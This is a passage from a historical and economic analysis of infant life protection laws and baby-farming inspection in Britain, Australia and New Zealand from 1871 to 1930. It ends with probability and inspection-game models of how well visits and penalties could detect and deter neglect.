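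The two women had divided the work in a way that suited the Act's exemptions. While a mother stayed in Sach's house, her baby was not kept apart from her, so Sach did not have to give notice of it. Galley reportedly paid £25 for the adoption, which was above the £20 limit. Walters's share was smaller, but she was supposed to deliver the baby to a new home, not bring it up, so it is doubtful whether the lump-sum rule covered her either. Neither woman is known to have given notice.

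Even if Walters had been required to give notice and had sent it on time, it could have arrived two days after she took the baby, leaving an inspector about a day to reach him. Her landlord, who happened to be a policeman, was much better placed to notice that babies arrived and soon disappeared. Detectives followed her and arrested her with the dead baby in her arms.

Regulating lying-in houses would have had a better chance. The 1871 committee had recommended it without success. Stoke Newington's medical officer wanted the houses licensed and required to notify the authority within 48 hours whenever a child entered or left. Those notices would have given an official a list of babies leaving Sach's house to check, though 48 hours would still have been too long to save this boy.

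### Rhoda Willis, 1907

In June 1907 Rhoda Willis accepted a few pounds to take a newborn girl and, according to her confession, killed her on the train home to Cardiff. Willis's landlady found the body, and Willis was hanged that August.

The lump-sum rule plainly covered this bargain, but Willis murdered the baby within the 48 hours allowed for giving notice, so she had not yet broken that duty. Visits after the child's arrival could not have saved this baby. Somebody would have had to check Willis before the family handed the child over, and the 1897 Act had abandoned that kind of check.

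These three cases are a harsh test of the Act because its supporters never expected it to stop determined murderers. They hoped to help the much larger number of babies who were badly fed, and a visit that improved a baby's feeding would not have led to a trial or a newspaper report. The cases do show how much the law depended on the carer to reveal herself. In Cardiff and London, the person who discovered the killer lived in the same house and had no duty under the Act.

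### The select committee of 1908

Herbert Samuel, a Home Office minister, introduced a bill on 10 February 1908 to consolidate the law on children. Hansard (1908) records him as saying that the 1897 Act had proved "ineffective in many respects" and left many loopholes for "evil-disposed persons". He proposed to close most of them at once. But well-informed people still disagreed about carers who took in only one child for regular payments, so he asked for a select committee to settle the question.

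The House appointed seven members the next day, and they also had to consider the age limit (Hansard, 1908). Their report and evidence (Select Committee on Infant Life Protection, 1908) went to the printer six weeks later, on 24 March. The committee recommended including homes with a single child and raising the age limit from five to seven. One member, John Gulland, told the Commons that the decision on single-child homes was unanimous.

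The National Conference on Infantile Mortality (1908) opened in Westminster on the day the report went to the printer, and it too asked Parliament to include carers with only one child.

Walter Guinness argued for keeping the exemption when the Commons resumed its debate on the bill. He said that members of the London County Council who dealt with infant protection feared great harm if the law covered carers paid weekly for one child. He accepted that carers who took lump sums needed inspection, but said that a parent who paid regularly stayed in touch with the carer, who had often taken the child out of affection. He argued that the duty to give notice would put off many of the best carers, even if authorities could make exceptions, and would hamper charities that helped unmarried mothers.

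But weekly payment did not ensure good care, as the death of Mary Anne Johnson's son had shown. A mother who lived at her employer's house might pay every week and hardly ever see her child.

The exemption was also hard to police, because an inspector who found one baby in a house could not see how the carer had been paid. If the carer said the money came weekly, the inspector would have had to find the mother and persuade her to talk, and she might have paid to keep the birth secret. Once the law covered every child kept for pay, an inspector would only need to establish that the carer was receiving money and was not a close relative. This would not make secret carers come forward, but it would remove their easiest lawful excuse.

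Guinness wanted stricter rules on lump sums. According to Hansard, he said that women often took three or four children for single payments when they lacked the means to support them, and the ratepayers had to keep the children when the money ran out. He asked for a power to inspect the home before the money changed hands and to check that the woman could afford to raise the child. This was close to the advance approval that the Lords had dropped in 1896 to spare respectable women the stigma of registration.

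He also returned to the question of who should pay. The bill would have excused the City of London from contributing to the county's costs. Hardly any carers lived in the City, but many women who worked there lived in the surrounding districts and needed carers for their children. Gulland suggested a cheaper way to staff the inspections in Scotland. Some town councils there had begun sending women health visitors to mothers of newborn babies, and he said these visitors could also inspect the nurse-children.

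Samuel accepted the committee's report. By October, the bill before the Lords covered children up to age seven and even homes with only one infant, with some exemptions (Hansard, 1908).

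## Notifying every paid placement in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, 1890–1930

Victoria, New South Wales and New Zealand covered carers with only one child years before the British Parliament agreed to do so, and their officials could also enter carers' homes. These were the two reforms that British campaigners most wanted, and the colonies' records show some of what could still go wrong once they were in place.

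### Victoria's police

In 1883, Victoria first required carers of children under two to register with local boards of health, but there was no regular inspection. The Infant Life Protection Act of 1890 gave the boards' job to the police. According to Find & Connect's *Infant Life Protection Act 1890, Victoria*, the Act applied to anyone who took charge of a child under two for more than three days, or to adopt the child. The adoption clause targeted people who collected babies and found them new parents for a fee.

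The Act came into force on 31 January 1891, but the government had not issued the regulations needed to carry it out. In November 1892 the Melbourne *Argus* called it "practically a dead letter" (quoted in Harris, 2010, *Victoria Police Involvement in the Infant Life Protection Act 1893-1908*). The regulations appeared in January 1893. They set up registers at a Melbourne police station and in thirty country towns, and allowed the police to inspect any house "from time to time as occasion may require". Each carer received a roll book for recording the children who came and went.

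That September the police arrested Frances Knorr for the murder of three infants, whose bodies were buried behind houses where she had lived in Brunswick, a Melbourne suburb. She had never registered as a carer, and was later hanged. The police command responded by ordering an immediate inspection of every registered carer, which might have improved some homes but could not have found anyone who, like Knorr, had not registered. Several country stations replied that they had no registered carers.

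Officers also visited some institutions exempt from the Act. The Victorian Infant Asylum and the Salvation Army's maternity home had the babies they boarded out brought back every month for inspection. The Female Refuge in Carlton did not check on its babies after they left until the police persuaded it to start monthly checks. British charities had claimed in 1890 that their own inspections were enough. In Melbourne that was true of the first two institutions but not of the Refuge, though all three were exempt.

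The Chief Commissioner of Police chose women volunteers to visit the registered homes. Most of them were middle-class and would not go into working-class districts, where most of the carers lived. In 1898 the police took over all the visits. A plain-clothes constable called on each carer every fortnight and sent headquarters a monthly report giving the children's names, their next of kin and the state of their bedding and feeding bottles.

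This was far more inspection than Britain had attempted, and it became too much for the police. By 1906 Victoria had more than 500 registered carers, so fortnightly inspections meant about 13,000 visits a year. The police also had to check new applicants and follow up children who had left. Constables complained that they had no time for other work. In 1907 Parliament transferred the job to the Department of Neglected Children and raised the age limit to five. The first paid woman inspector started the following February, though she could not have made all the visits by herself.

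Officials could also choose not to know where a child had gone. In 1901 a doctor asked the Chief Commissioner to let a two-year-old boy go to a new home without the police interfering or giving out information about his parentage. The Commissioner asked for a private explanation and agreed. When the man who came for the boy refused to sign the roll book, the carer, Margaret Nicol, protested that influence could excuse one person while "a poor servant girl has to tell all her business". The boy went to the head of a country school, and nothing in Harris's account suggests that he came to harm. The carer had kept the rules, but the record lacked the name of the person who took him because the official in charge of the system had allowed the omission.

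### New South Wales and lump sums

The New South Wales Parliament's *An Act to provide for the Protection of Children*, passed in March 1892, required a carer who took in a child under three for pay to accept the money in periodical instalments, paid no more than four weeks ahead and worth no more than 20s a week. She could therefore be holding at most £4 in advance payments when a child died. A lump sum needed a written order from a justice of the peace, who had to set out the terms and report the order to the Chief Officer, the official in charge. Breaking the rule could bring a fine of £100 and a year's hard labour.

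The Act also dealt with William Brewer's objection that a carer needed the security of a lump sum. A parent could hand the whole sum to the Chief Officer, who had to accept it and pay the carer in instalments. The carer was then sure of her money for as long as the child stayed with her, and gained nothing if it died.

Other sections of the law covered go-betweens and maternity homes. A carer had to register each child, usually within seven days, and report at once if she moved or gave the child up. If she moved to another district, the registrar had to send a copy of the entry to the registrar there. Taking a baby from a lying-in home without its mother required the Chief Officer's written consent. Under that rule, Amelia Sach's house in Finchley would have needed an official's written consent to hand a baby to Annie Walters lawfully.

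All of this still depended on people obeying the law. In November 1892 the *Argus* pointed to a baby farmer in Sydney implicated in the deaths of several children. Some may have died before the Act was passed, so the case is poor evidence that the payment rules failed. It does show that such a household could still exist after months under the new law.

### New Zealand's licence

New Zealand hanged Minnie Dean, a carer convicted of murdering a baby, in August 1895. It already had an infant life protection law, dating from 1893. The *Infant Life Protection Act 1896* replaced that law and required a carer to obtain a licence before taking in even one child under four for more than three days. Three householders had to recommend her. A police inspector then reported on her character and her house, and the Commissioner of Police could refuse the licence. Charley's failed bill of 1871 had proposed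 much the same system.

A licensed carer recorded each child's parents, the price and the person who brought the child. That person had to sign the entry, which made it harder for the carer to invent a go-between, although a go-between could still sign a false name. Nobody could remove the child without a warrant from the police, who first had to be satisfied that whoever was collecting the child was entitled to do so.

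The coroner had to hold an inquest after any death, even if a doctor was willing to certify natural causes. The coroner had to investigate how the carer had treated the child as well as the immediate cause of death, and send a special report to the Minister of Justice. This was a sensible response to cases in which a baby had starved but the death certificate named only the final illness, though a coroner who arrived after the death would still have struggled to establish how the baby had been fed over the preceding weeks.

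The Act did not limit lump sums. It relied on keeping unsuitable carers out, while New South Wales relied more on payment rules that kept carers from profiting when a baby died. Licensing would have done little to stop a woman who had a good reputation and needed money, and the payment rules could not help an honest carer who did not know how to feed a baby.

### Part I of the Children Act

Britain required notice rather than a licence, and did not limit payments. Part I of the UK Parliament's *Children Act, 1908* required anyone paid to look after a child under seven, away from its parents, to notify the local authority within 48 hours. Stays of 48 hours or less were exempt. A carer who first took a child for nothing and later agreed to be paid had to give notice then.

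| | New South Wales, 1892 | New Zealand, 1896 | Britain, 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Under three | Under four | Under seven |
| Approval before the child arrives | Only for two or more children | Always | None |
| Lump sums | Only on a justice's order | Allowed, but recorded | Allowed, but a court could take the money if the carer gave no notice |
| When the child leaves | Carer reports it at once | Police warrant needed | Carer reports it within 48 hours |
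| After a death | Police inquire and advise on an inquest | Inquest | Inquest unless a doctor's certificate satisfies the coroner |

The Act fixed several weaknesses in the 1897 law. The duty to report who had taken a child away now applied to every paid placement, including single children taken for a lump sum. Failing to give notice of a child taken for a lump sum became an offence, and the maximum fine rose from £5 to £25. The 1897 rules on inquiries, visits and warrants stayed much the same.

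It also banned carers from insuring the lives of children in their care. In law a carer had "no interest in the life of the child", so she could not benefit from a policy on it. She committed an offence if she tried to take one out, directly or indirectly, and so did a company that knowingly sold her one. The ban could work without anyone watching how she fed the baby, because insurers kept records and risked prosecution. A carer might still have lied to the insurer about whose child it was, and the ban did not cover the lump sums that carers were paid.

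An authority could not refuse a carer in advance unless she had a relevant conviction, had lost a child under a removal order, or was using premises from which a child had been removed. Relatives and genuine charities were still exempt, and local rates still paid for the visits.

### London after 1908

The new law greatly increased the number of homes and children that officials in London knew about. On 31 March 1909, just before Part I came into force, London County Council's officers were inspecting 268 homes with 668 infants. The council reported that by the end of 1912 they were inspecting 2,876 homes with 3,728 infants. That is fewer than 1.2 extra children for each extra home, so most of the added homes must have had a single child. Raising the age limit from five to seven accounts for some of the growth. Even so, the council had previously known about fewer than a fifth as many children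 as it was supervising by 1912. In 1896 the Lords had said that an authority could hardly hope to find children like the ones added.

The London County Council employed two men and eight women for this work (1912). By 1920 it employed two men and fourteen women, and the number of homes had fallen to 2,296. If the women did all the routine visiting in both years, the average fell from about 360 homes per woman to about 164.

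London County Council's *Annual report of the Council, 1920. Vol. III. Public Health* (1920) describes how the council divided the work between visitors and sanitary staff. A visitor called on each carer from time to time, checked that the children were getting proper care and advised on feeding. If a baby was ailing, she urged the carer to take it to the local infant welfare centre and then made sure that the carer followed the treatment. By 1922 she could also ask one of the council's doctors to examine a child she was unsure about. Sanitary staff inspected the home of each new carer, and of any carer who moved.

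The two men did work that the council called "more or less of a detective nature". They answered newspaper advertisements to trace carers who had not given notice, looked for those who had moved without telling anyone, and checked that children who were supposed to have gone back to relatives in London had arrived. This last check mattered because a carer who had sold or killed a child could easily have written that its mother had collected it.

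London County Council reported that visitors made about 29,000 visits to roughly 1,800 homes in 1931, or about one visit to each home every three weeks. In 1932 thirteen qualified nurses made 27,768 visits, more than forty a week each, which was a larger operation than any Samuel Babey had run.

Of the 966 sanitary inspection reports in 1920, 346 recorded overcrowding, sanitary defects or both. The council asked overcrowded carers to find better housing or give up the child, and most gave up the child because of the housing shortage. Enforcing the standard therefore meant that these children needed another home in the same crowded city.

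In 32 of 1,006 cases in 1921, and 68 of 687 in 1931, the child had gone before the sanitary inspector came. Many of these were probably short stays that ended innocently, and a visitor may already have seen the child. But an authority that learned of placements only after they began was bound to arrive too late for some.

Inspecting homes before placement could identify unsuitable ones, as an arrangement described in the London County Council report for 1920 shows. A war pensions committee was placing the neglected children of soldiers and sailors, and it asked the council to inspect the homes first. The council's officers looked at 252 homes and advised against 47, nearly one in five. The proportion may be different for London's ordinary carers, since these homes were not a sample of them. But the same officers had no general power to reject an ordinary carer's home before a child arrived.

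### Deaths among nursed infants

The council published the number of nursed infants who died each year. Dividing by the number on its books gives an approximate death rate.

| Year | Infants on the books | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | Removals by the council | Infringements found | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 3,114 | 51 | 16 | 33 | 432 | 16 |
| 1920 | 2,952 | 26 | 9 | 14 | 318 | 16 |
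| 1921 | 2,801 | 42 | 15 | 20 | 302 | 26 |
| 1925 | 3,540 | 38 | 11 | 3 | 263 | 2 |
| 1928 | 3,052 | 33 | 11 | 5 | 153 | 5 |

The rate was about 30 per 1,000 in 1918 and about 7 per 1,000 in 1932. Both are far lower than the rates Parliament heard in 1872, but a fair comparison is hard to find.

The medical officer for the City of London (1919) gave a death rate of 85 per 1,000 births for all London babies that year, five times the rate for nursed infants. But that rate covers only the first year of life, when children were most likely to die, while the council's figure covers children up to the age of seven. If the 3,114 nursed infants of 1919 were spread evenly across those seven years, about 445 of them were under one. At the ordinary London rate, 38 of those babies would have died, leaving 13 deaths among the 2,669 older children. So the council's figures are compatible with nursed babies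 dying about as often as other babies.

Even that would have been an achievement, since illegitimate infants had once died far more often than others. But it might also make the carers look better than they were. In the City of London, 60 per cent of infant deaths in 1919 happened in the first month of life, though the City was so small that this was probably nine deaths out of fifteen. A baby who reached a carer at six weeks old had already survived the most dangerous period and should have had better prospects than a newborn. Without the children's ages, we cannot tell which of these effects was larger.

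The visitors may have deserved some of the credit for the fall after 1918, but several other things were happening:

- 1918 was the year of the influenza pandemic, so deaths would probably have fallen afterwards whatever the council did.
- Babies were becoming safer everywhere in London. London County Council put the infant death rate at 140 per 1,000 births in 1902 and 103 in 1910, and by 1919 it was 85.
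- The council itself said that the infant welfare centres had "produced very beneficial results". Visitors sent children there, but the doctors and nurses at the centres treated them.
- Weekly fees had risen from about 5s before the war to at least 12s 6d. Much of this was inflation, though some carers may have had more to spend on food.
- The council had trouble finding carers for young infants, and two new adoption societies were placing large numbers of children. If fewer babies were going to paid carers, the children on the books would have been older and less likely to die.

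The yearly totals also varied by chance. London County Council called the 26 deaths of 1920 "exceedingly satisfactory" and hoped for a further fall, but there were 42 the next year and 52 the year after. The council recorded an average of 38 deaths a year from 1921 to 1928, and with that average, chance alone could easily produce anything from 26 to 50 in a single year.

The council, like Babey, lacked a fair comparison group. The 22 homes it exempted from official inspection in 1912 could not serve as one, because it could exempt only homes it already thought well run, and their 58 children were far too few to show a difference in deaths.

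Inquests rarely blamed anyone. In 1920 the coroners held five, and found that three children had died from natural causes, one from swallowing spirits of salts (hydrochloric acid) and one from being run over by a motor-bus. The council reported that the carer was not to blame in any of the fifteen inquests of 1931 and 1932. These verdicts are more reassuring than Victorian ones because a nurse had usually been seeing the child every few weeks.

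Murder trials are a less useful guide. Grey (2009), in *More Ignorant and Stupid than Wilfully Cruel*, argues that the 1908 Act immediately changed homicide prosecutions of carers in England and Wales by removing the automatic presumption of malice when a fostered or adopted child died in suspicious circumstances. The last two high-profile trials were in 1907 and 1919. If Grey is right, high-profile trials may have stopped partly because courts had begun to see carers differently and partly because fewer carers were killing children.

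### Fewer offences

Infringements fell faster than the number of carers. The council found 17 for every 100 carers on its books in 1919 and 7 in 1928. Better compliance is a reasonable explanation, since carers had had twenty years to learn the rules by then. But the rate would also have fallen if inspectors had looked less hard, or if carers who broke the rules had become better at hiding it.

Between 1919 and 1928 it found 2,760 infringements and dealt with nearly all of them by letter. It brought 105 prosecutions, of which 102 ended in conviction. The sixteen convictions of 1920 brought in £35 8s in penalties and costs, a little over £2 each, although two of the offenders went to prison. A decent carer who gave notice late hardly deserved more than a warning, but the risk of a £2 penalty would hardly deter somebody who meant to make £50 from a baby. The law therefore depended heavily on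 the two men who read the advertisements.

The council also removed fewer children, down from 33 in 1919 to no more than seven a year from 1923 to 1928. The homes may well have improved, but the council's only "place of safety" was a workhouse, and a visitor might reasonably have left a child in a mediocre home rather than send it there. These figures also leave out children whom carers gave up after a warning.

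### What London still wanted

In April 1912 the council asked the government to forbid lump-sum adoptions without its written approval, because carers had "grossly abused" the system in many cases. Eight years later it asked for a much wider reform. The proposals, set out in the London County Council report for 1920, are a good guide to what its inspectors kept running into:

- **Registration of carers**, with a power to refuse or remove anyone unsuitable. This would have brought back the advance check that Parliament gave up in 1897.
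- **Notice from anyone who arranged a placement**, so that go-betweens would have to identify themselves even if they never kept the child.
- **Control of lump sums.** Taking one would be illegal except on conditions the council approved, and a child taken for one could not move to another carer without its consent.
- **A reversed burden of proof.** A carer who said she had taken a child for nothing would have to prove it. Under the 1908 Act the prosecution had to show that somebody had paid her.
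- **A wider offence of obstruction.** The Act punished the carer for refusing a visitor, and the council wanted to punish anyone else in the house who did.
- **More time to prosecute**, counted from the day the council discovered an offence.

After twelve years of visiting, the council was asking for its register to be restored. Notification showed where most honest carers were, but it could not stop an unsuitable woman from receiving a child. Such a woman could also defeat an inquiry by saying that she had not been paid.

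London County Council noted that the Minister of Health had taken no definite action by the end of 1923. In 1921, a government committee on adoption had suggested that the law should cover children up to fourteen, including those taken without payment, and that local authorities should make sure a lump sum was spent on the child. London County Council reported that the committee also wanted a judicial authority to approve adoptions, an idea Parliament adopted in 1926. A court could then appoint the council to look after a child's interests before the adoption became final, but people could still take a child without going to court.

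### Crossing the boundary

A carer who moved to another district had to notify both the old authority and the new one. If she told neither, the new authority had no reason to look for her. The Act did not require the old authority to pass on what it knew, whereas a registrar in New South Wales had to do so. London's two male inspectors tried to trace such women, but they worked for only one county.

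Lying-in homes could avoid inspection even more simply, by leaving London. An Act of 1915 gave London its own power to register and inspect them. The council could refuse to register an owner of bad character, and in 1920 it closed one home after a court hearing that lasted several days. London County Council (1925) reported that the "undesirable home" had gradually disappeared from London. It also reported that while London alone had these powers, such homes had tended to move into the neighbouring counties to avoid inspection. Some of the improvement inside London therefore came from homes moving elsewhere, and a mother who travelled to one of them was no safer than before.

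Several neighbouring authorities obtained similar powers, which meant an owner had to move further away to avoid registration. The Nursing Homes Registration Act of 1927 replaced London's local law on 1 July 1928 and made registration a general requirement, so an owner could no longer avoid it by moving to the next county.

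## What a register and a visit can prove: a worked model

By the late 1920s, London County Council could tell a mother that it had the name of her baby's carer, that an official had seen the house and that a nurse called every few weeks. But she most wanted to know how the carer treated the baby between visits. Registers and visits can support five different claims, and good evidence for one may be very weak evidence for another.

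| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The carer exists and lives at this address | Her notice, and a call at the house | She may have other children there, or move next week |
| She seems fit | References, past convictions, an interview | A dangerous woman may have good references |
| The house is adequate | A look at the rooms, the beds and the number of children | A baby can starve in a clean house |
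| The child is healthy today | Undressing, examining and weighing the child | The carer may have shown the visitor a different child |
| The carer looks after the child well between visits | Weight over several visits, neighbours' accounts, surprise calls, a count of deaths among all her children | Cruelty that leaves no mark |

One advertiser in Waugh's *Baby Farming* printed her real name and address and gave the newspaper her vicar as a reference. She also promised, for £50, that a lady's child would not be born alive. An official who checked her address would have found it correct, and the vicar might well have vouched for her.

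The Infant Life Protection Act of 1897 required inspectors to satisfy themselves about each child's "proper maintenance". An inspector could see only the conditions during the visit, but a child's body can show evidence of its care in earlier months. Three of the five children whom Waugh's society found in a labourer's back room were nearly two, and none of them could walk. In another house, a child had raw sores round its eyes, which a visitor could have noticed in a minute, but only a neighbour could report that it cried all day and nobody picked it up.

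### The chance of catching neglect

Suppose an authority visits the carers it knows about. Let c be its coverage, the share of all placements it knows about, and suppose for now that it is as likely to know about a neglectful carer as a good one. Let q be the chance that a visitor recognises neglect on one visit, and n the number of visits to each home while the neglect is going on.

A single visit misses the neglect with probability 1 − q. If each visit is an independent chance to notice, all n visits miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Visitors reach only a share c of the neglected children, which makes the overall chance of detection:

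c × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

The values in this table are invented, because nobody measured q and nobody knew the true coverage.

| | c | q | n | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 7.6% |
| Twice as many visits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 | 9.4% |
| Visitors twice as likely to recognise neglect | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | 9.7% |
| Twice the coverage | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 15.2% |

With coverage of 10 per cent, detection cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many visits inspectors make. Four visits catch about three-quarters of the neglect in the homes on the list, so most of what the authority misses is in homes that are not on it. London had 41 registered houses in the 1890s, and on these assumptions the council would have done better to look for unregistered carers than to visit the registered ones more often.

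Each extra visit to the same home also adds less than the one before. The first catches 30 per cent of neglect, the second another 21 per cent and the third about 15 per cent. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies how an inspector should divide its resources between two parties, and finds that under diminishing returns like these it should spread them over both. Suppose an authority can afford 400 visits in a town with 1,000 placements. Four visits to each of 100 homes would catch 7.6 per cent of the neglect in the town, while one visit to each of 400 homes would catch 12 per cent. But the authority would first have to spend money finding the other 300 homes.

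An individual mother could learn much more about her own carer from the same visits than the authority could learn about the town. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 visited carers are neglectful. After four visits to each, about 12 of the 50 would still have a clean record, along with the 950 good carers. A mother who knew that her carer was in this group could put the chance of neglect at a little over 1 per cent, down from 5 per cent. Low coverage would not affect her estimate, because her carer is on the list. She would still have to rely on the carer not changing.

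### When the assumptions fail

**Announced visits.** A carer who knows when the visitor is coming can wash the child and air the room. If this lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1, the detection rate from four visits falls from 7.6 to 3.4 per cent. Some evidence survives a warning, because a starving baby cannot regain several pounds overnight. But the carer can still hide the child, as Margaret Waters did.

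The formula assumes that all the visits happen while the neglect is going on. If a carer starves a baby to death in six weeks and the visitor comes every thirteen weeks, as under the 1871 bill, the chance of a visit during those six weeks is less than half. With q at 0.3, the authority would catch about 14 per cent of such cases among the homes it visited. With a visit every three weeks, London's rate in 1931, it would catch 51 per cent. More frequent visits therefore help much more against fast neglect than the first table suggests.

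Suppose an inspector repeats her mistakes from visit to visit. She recognises neglect 60 per cent of the time in half of the neglectful homes but never in the other half, perhaps because she always mistakes wasting for illness. Her average on a single visit is still 30 per cent, but four visits now give an overall detection rate of 4.9 per cent, and eight give only 5.0. Splitting the four visits between two inspectors with unrelated blind spots would raise the rate to 6.6 per cent, so adding a second inspector may help more than many further visits by the first.

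Suppose that neglectful carers tend to avoid the register. A town has 1,000 placements, of which 50 are neglectful, and only one of those 50 is among the 100 on the register. The chance of catching neglect falls to 1.5 per cent, yet the register looks like a success because only 1 per cent of registered homes are neglectful, compared with more than 5 per cent of the rest. If the authority then doubles the register by adding 100 honest carers, the chance of catching neglect does not change. Samuel Babey, London's inspector, could have seen this contrast between registered and unregistered homes even if his visits had not improved any of them.

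Visitors can also see neglect where there is none. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test, which can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm. Suppose a visitor wrongly suspects one good carer in twenty. If she visits 1,000 homes once each and 50 are neglectful, she will rightly suspect 15 of the 50 neglectful carers and wrongly suspect about 48 of the 950 good ones. Acting on suspicion alone would therefore mostly punish good carers, who might then give up the work.

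### What the carer gained by neglect

If decent care cost 5s a week, a premium of £10 would pay for 40 weeks. After that, each week the child lived would cost the carer 5s of her own money. But she would have a financial interest in the child's death from the first day, because each week of proper care used up 5s that she could otherwise keep. If the child died after four weeks, she would have £9 left.

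In *The Seven Curses of London* (1869), Greenwood reprinted an advertisement from a self-described widow who would nurse a child for 15s a month, or adopt one under two months old for £12. At her monthly price, £12 would last sixteen months, so it would run out before the child was a year and a half old. Greenwood saw that each day the adopter kept up the pretence, "the value of the blood-money that came with it diminishes".

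He thought that professional adopters abandoned children more often than they killed them, because a body attracted attention and a burial cost money. In his account, the adopter took a child to a distant part of town, at an age when it could walk but not yet talk, and left it there. If he was right, counting deaths would have missed much of the harm, and an authority would also have had to check where each living child went.

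Weekly pay avoided the worst of this, but it gave the carer a reason to keep the child alive as cheaply as possible. If she received 2s 6d a week and spent 5s, she would lose £6 10s in a year. If she spent only 1s 6d, she would gain a shilling for every week the child survived. Waugh described a couple with four children in one small room who lived on what they saved out of the children's keep.

Raising the fee made decent care affordable but did not guarantee it. Waugh described one mother who paid 12s a week for two children, or 6s each, when decent care cost 5s each. By his account, she visited regularly and could see that they were wasting away, and one died. Waugh believed she had put them there so that they would die, in which case neither the fee nor the visits could have protected them.

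Another mother wrote to an advertiser that she could not afford £40 at once, and offered £20 immediately and £20 in a year. This was better for the child than she may have realised. If the baby died after four weeks, the carer would have £19 left from the first payment. If the carer looked after it properly for a year, she would have spent £13, and after the second payment she would have £27. The danger would return once the carer had been paid in full. She might also hide a death to collect the second £20, but the mother had asked to see the child, and a visit just before the second payment would have made that harder.

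### Whether a fine could outweigh a premium

The £5 maximum fine under the 1872 and 1897 Acts was for breaking their rules, not for neglect itself. Even if every neglectful carer had paid the maximum, a carer who had kept £9 of a premium would still have been £4 better off. With a 7.6 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have averaged 7s 7d per neglectful carer.

The courts could send her to prison for six months instead. A woman who earned 7s a week would lose about £9 in wages, and might also lose her home, her own children and her reputation. To outweigh a £9 gain at a 7.6 per cent chance of detection, prison would have to seem as bad to her as losing £118, more than six years' wages. It may have seemed that bad to some women, but Amelia Dyer served the full six months and went back to the trade.

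Heavier penalties existed outside the infant life law. Under the 1889 *Children Protection Act*, cruelty could bring a £25 fine or three months in prison in a magistrates' court, and a £100 fine, two years in prison or both after a jury trial. The court could increase the fine if the offender had an interest in the child's death. Murder carried the death penalty. With a £100 fine, the average penalty comes to £7 12s, which is close to the £9 gain, and prison could easily make up the difference. But this calculation assumes that every detection led to a conviction, which is far too generous because starvation had long been difficult to prove.

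The gap between these penalties also gave bad carers a reason to stay off the register. Suppose the authority visits every registered carer and catches 76 per cent of neglect among them, but finds only one unregistered carer in ten. If the cruelty fine is £25, a neglectful carer who registers would pay £19 on average. If she stays unregistered, she would pay £3 on average, even if the court fines her £25 for cruelty and another £5 for not registering when she is caught. Raising only the cruelty fine would widen the difference.

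Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the general form of this reasoning. He assumed that a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from using her time and resources in some other way. If she is indifferent to risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty matters, so a 90 per cent chance of a £10 fine and a 10 per cent chance of a £90 fine deter her equally. Police and courts are expensive and fines cost society very little, so the cheapest policy seems to be to catch very few offenders and impose very large fines on those who are caught.

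Becker gave several reasons not to go that far. People who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a bigger penalty, and he thought most offenders were in this group. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. Many offenders cannot pay. He cited a study in which about half of the people convicted of minor offences could not afford their fines, and accepted that courts would have to punish such people partly in other ways, such as prison. A large fine would not have deterred most nurses, because they could not have paid it.

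His theory also suggests a gentler policy, which is to pay properly for honest care. This could deter a carer from neglect because she compares it with her other ways of making a living.

### Rewarding what a visitor can see

Becker's offender chooses whether to break the law, but a carer also chooses how to divide her day. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested skills.

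They proved a stronger result about a builder working on somebody's home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is careful. Suppose that a careless job is worthless however quickly he finishes, that an hour spent on either task is equally tiring, and that he is willing to do some work without extra reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom compared three kinds of contract:

- **A bonus for finishing on time** makes him spend all his effort on speed and none on care, so the job is worthless.
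- **A penalty for finishing on time** makes him ignore speed and do less work overall.
- **A fixed wage** leaves him willing to do his ordinary amount of work and to divide it as the owner asks, so it is the best of the three.

A carer who knew that the visitor always looked at the bedding might spend her morning washing sheets while the baby lay hungry. This would be a danger with an overworked woman who meant well. Fixed pay would help in her case only because she was willing to do some of the unmeasured work anyway, so it would not help with a carer who wanted the child to die.

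A premium was also fixed, whatever the carer did, but unlike the builder's wage, it had to cover the milk. She could keep whatever she did not spend, which gave her an incentive to buy less. An authority could have weakened this incentive by supplying the milk itself, though a dishonest carer might have sold it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a principal can encourage an unmeasured task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. The 1897 Act's limit on the number of young children in a home worked this way, because a carer who could not earn more by taking a fifth baby had more time for the other four. Better measurement also helps. A baby's weight gain over months is better evidence of care than a clean floor, because a carer can clean a floor in an hour but can hardly make a baby gain weight without feeding it. She could still leave a well-fed baby alone all day, though,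 and its weight would not reveal this.

### When the inspector has a choice too

So far the chance of a visit has been fixed, but inspectors also decide how hard to look. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections under, for example, a nuclear test ban. Economists and mathematicians call such problems inspection games.

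Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the simplest version. In terms of infant care, a carer gains g from neglect and pays a penalty F if a visitor comes. A visit costs the inspector k, and catching an offender is worth r to her. If the inspector always visited, no carer would neglect a child. Visits would then be a waste of money, so she would stop, and neglect would pay again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent:

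- The carer is indifferent when the chance of a visit multiplied by F equals g, so the inspector visits with probability g/F.
- The inspector is indifferent when the chance of neglect multiplied by r equals k, so the carer neglects with probability k/r.

Suppose neglect gains a carer £9, the penalty is £100, a visit costs 5s and a catch is worth £5 to the inspector. The inspector then visits 9 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of carers neglect the children in their care. If Parliament doubles the penalty to £200, the inspector visits half as often and neglect stays at 5 per cent, because the penalty appears only in the formula for visits.

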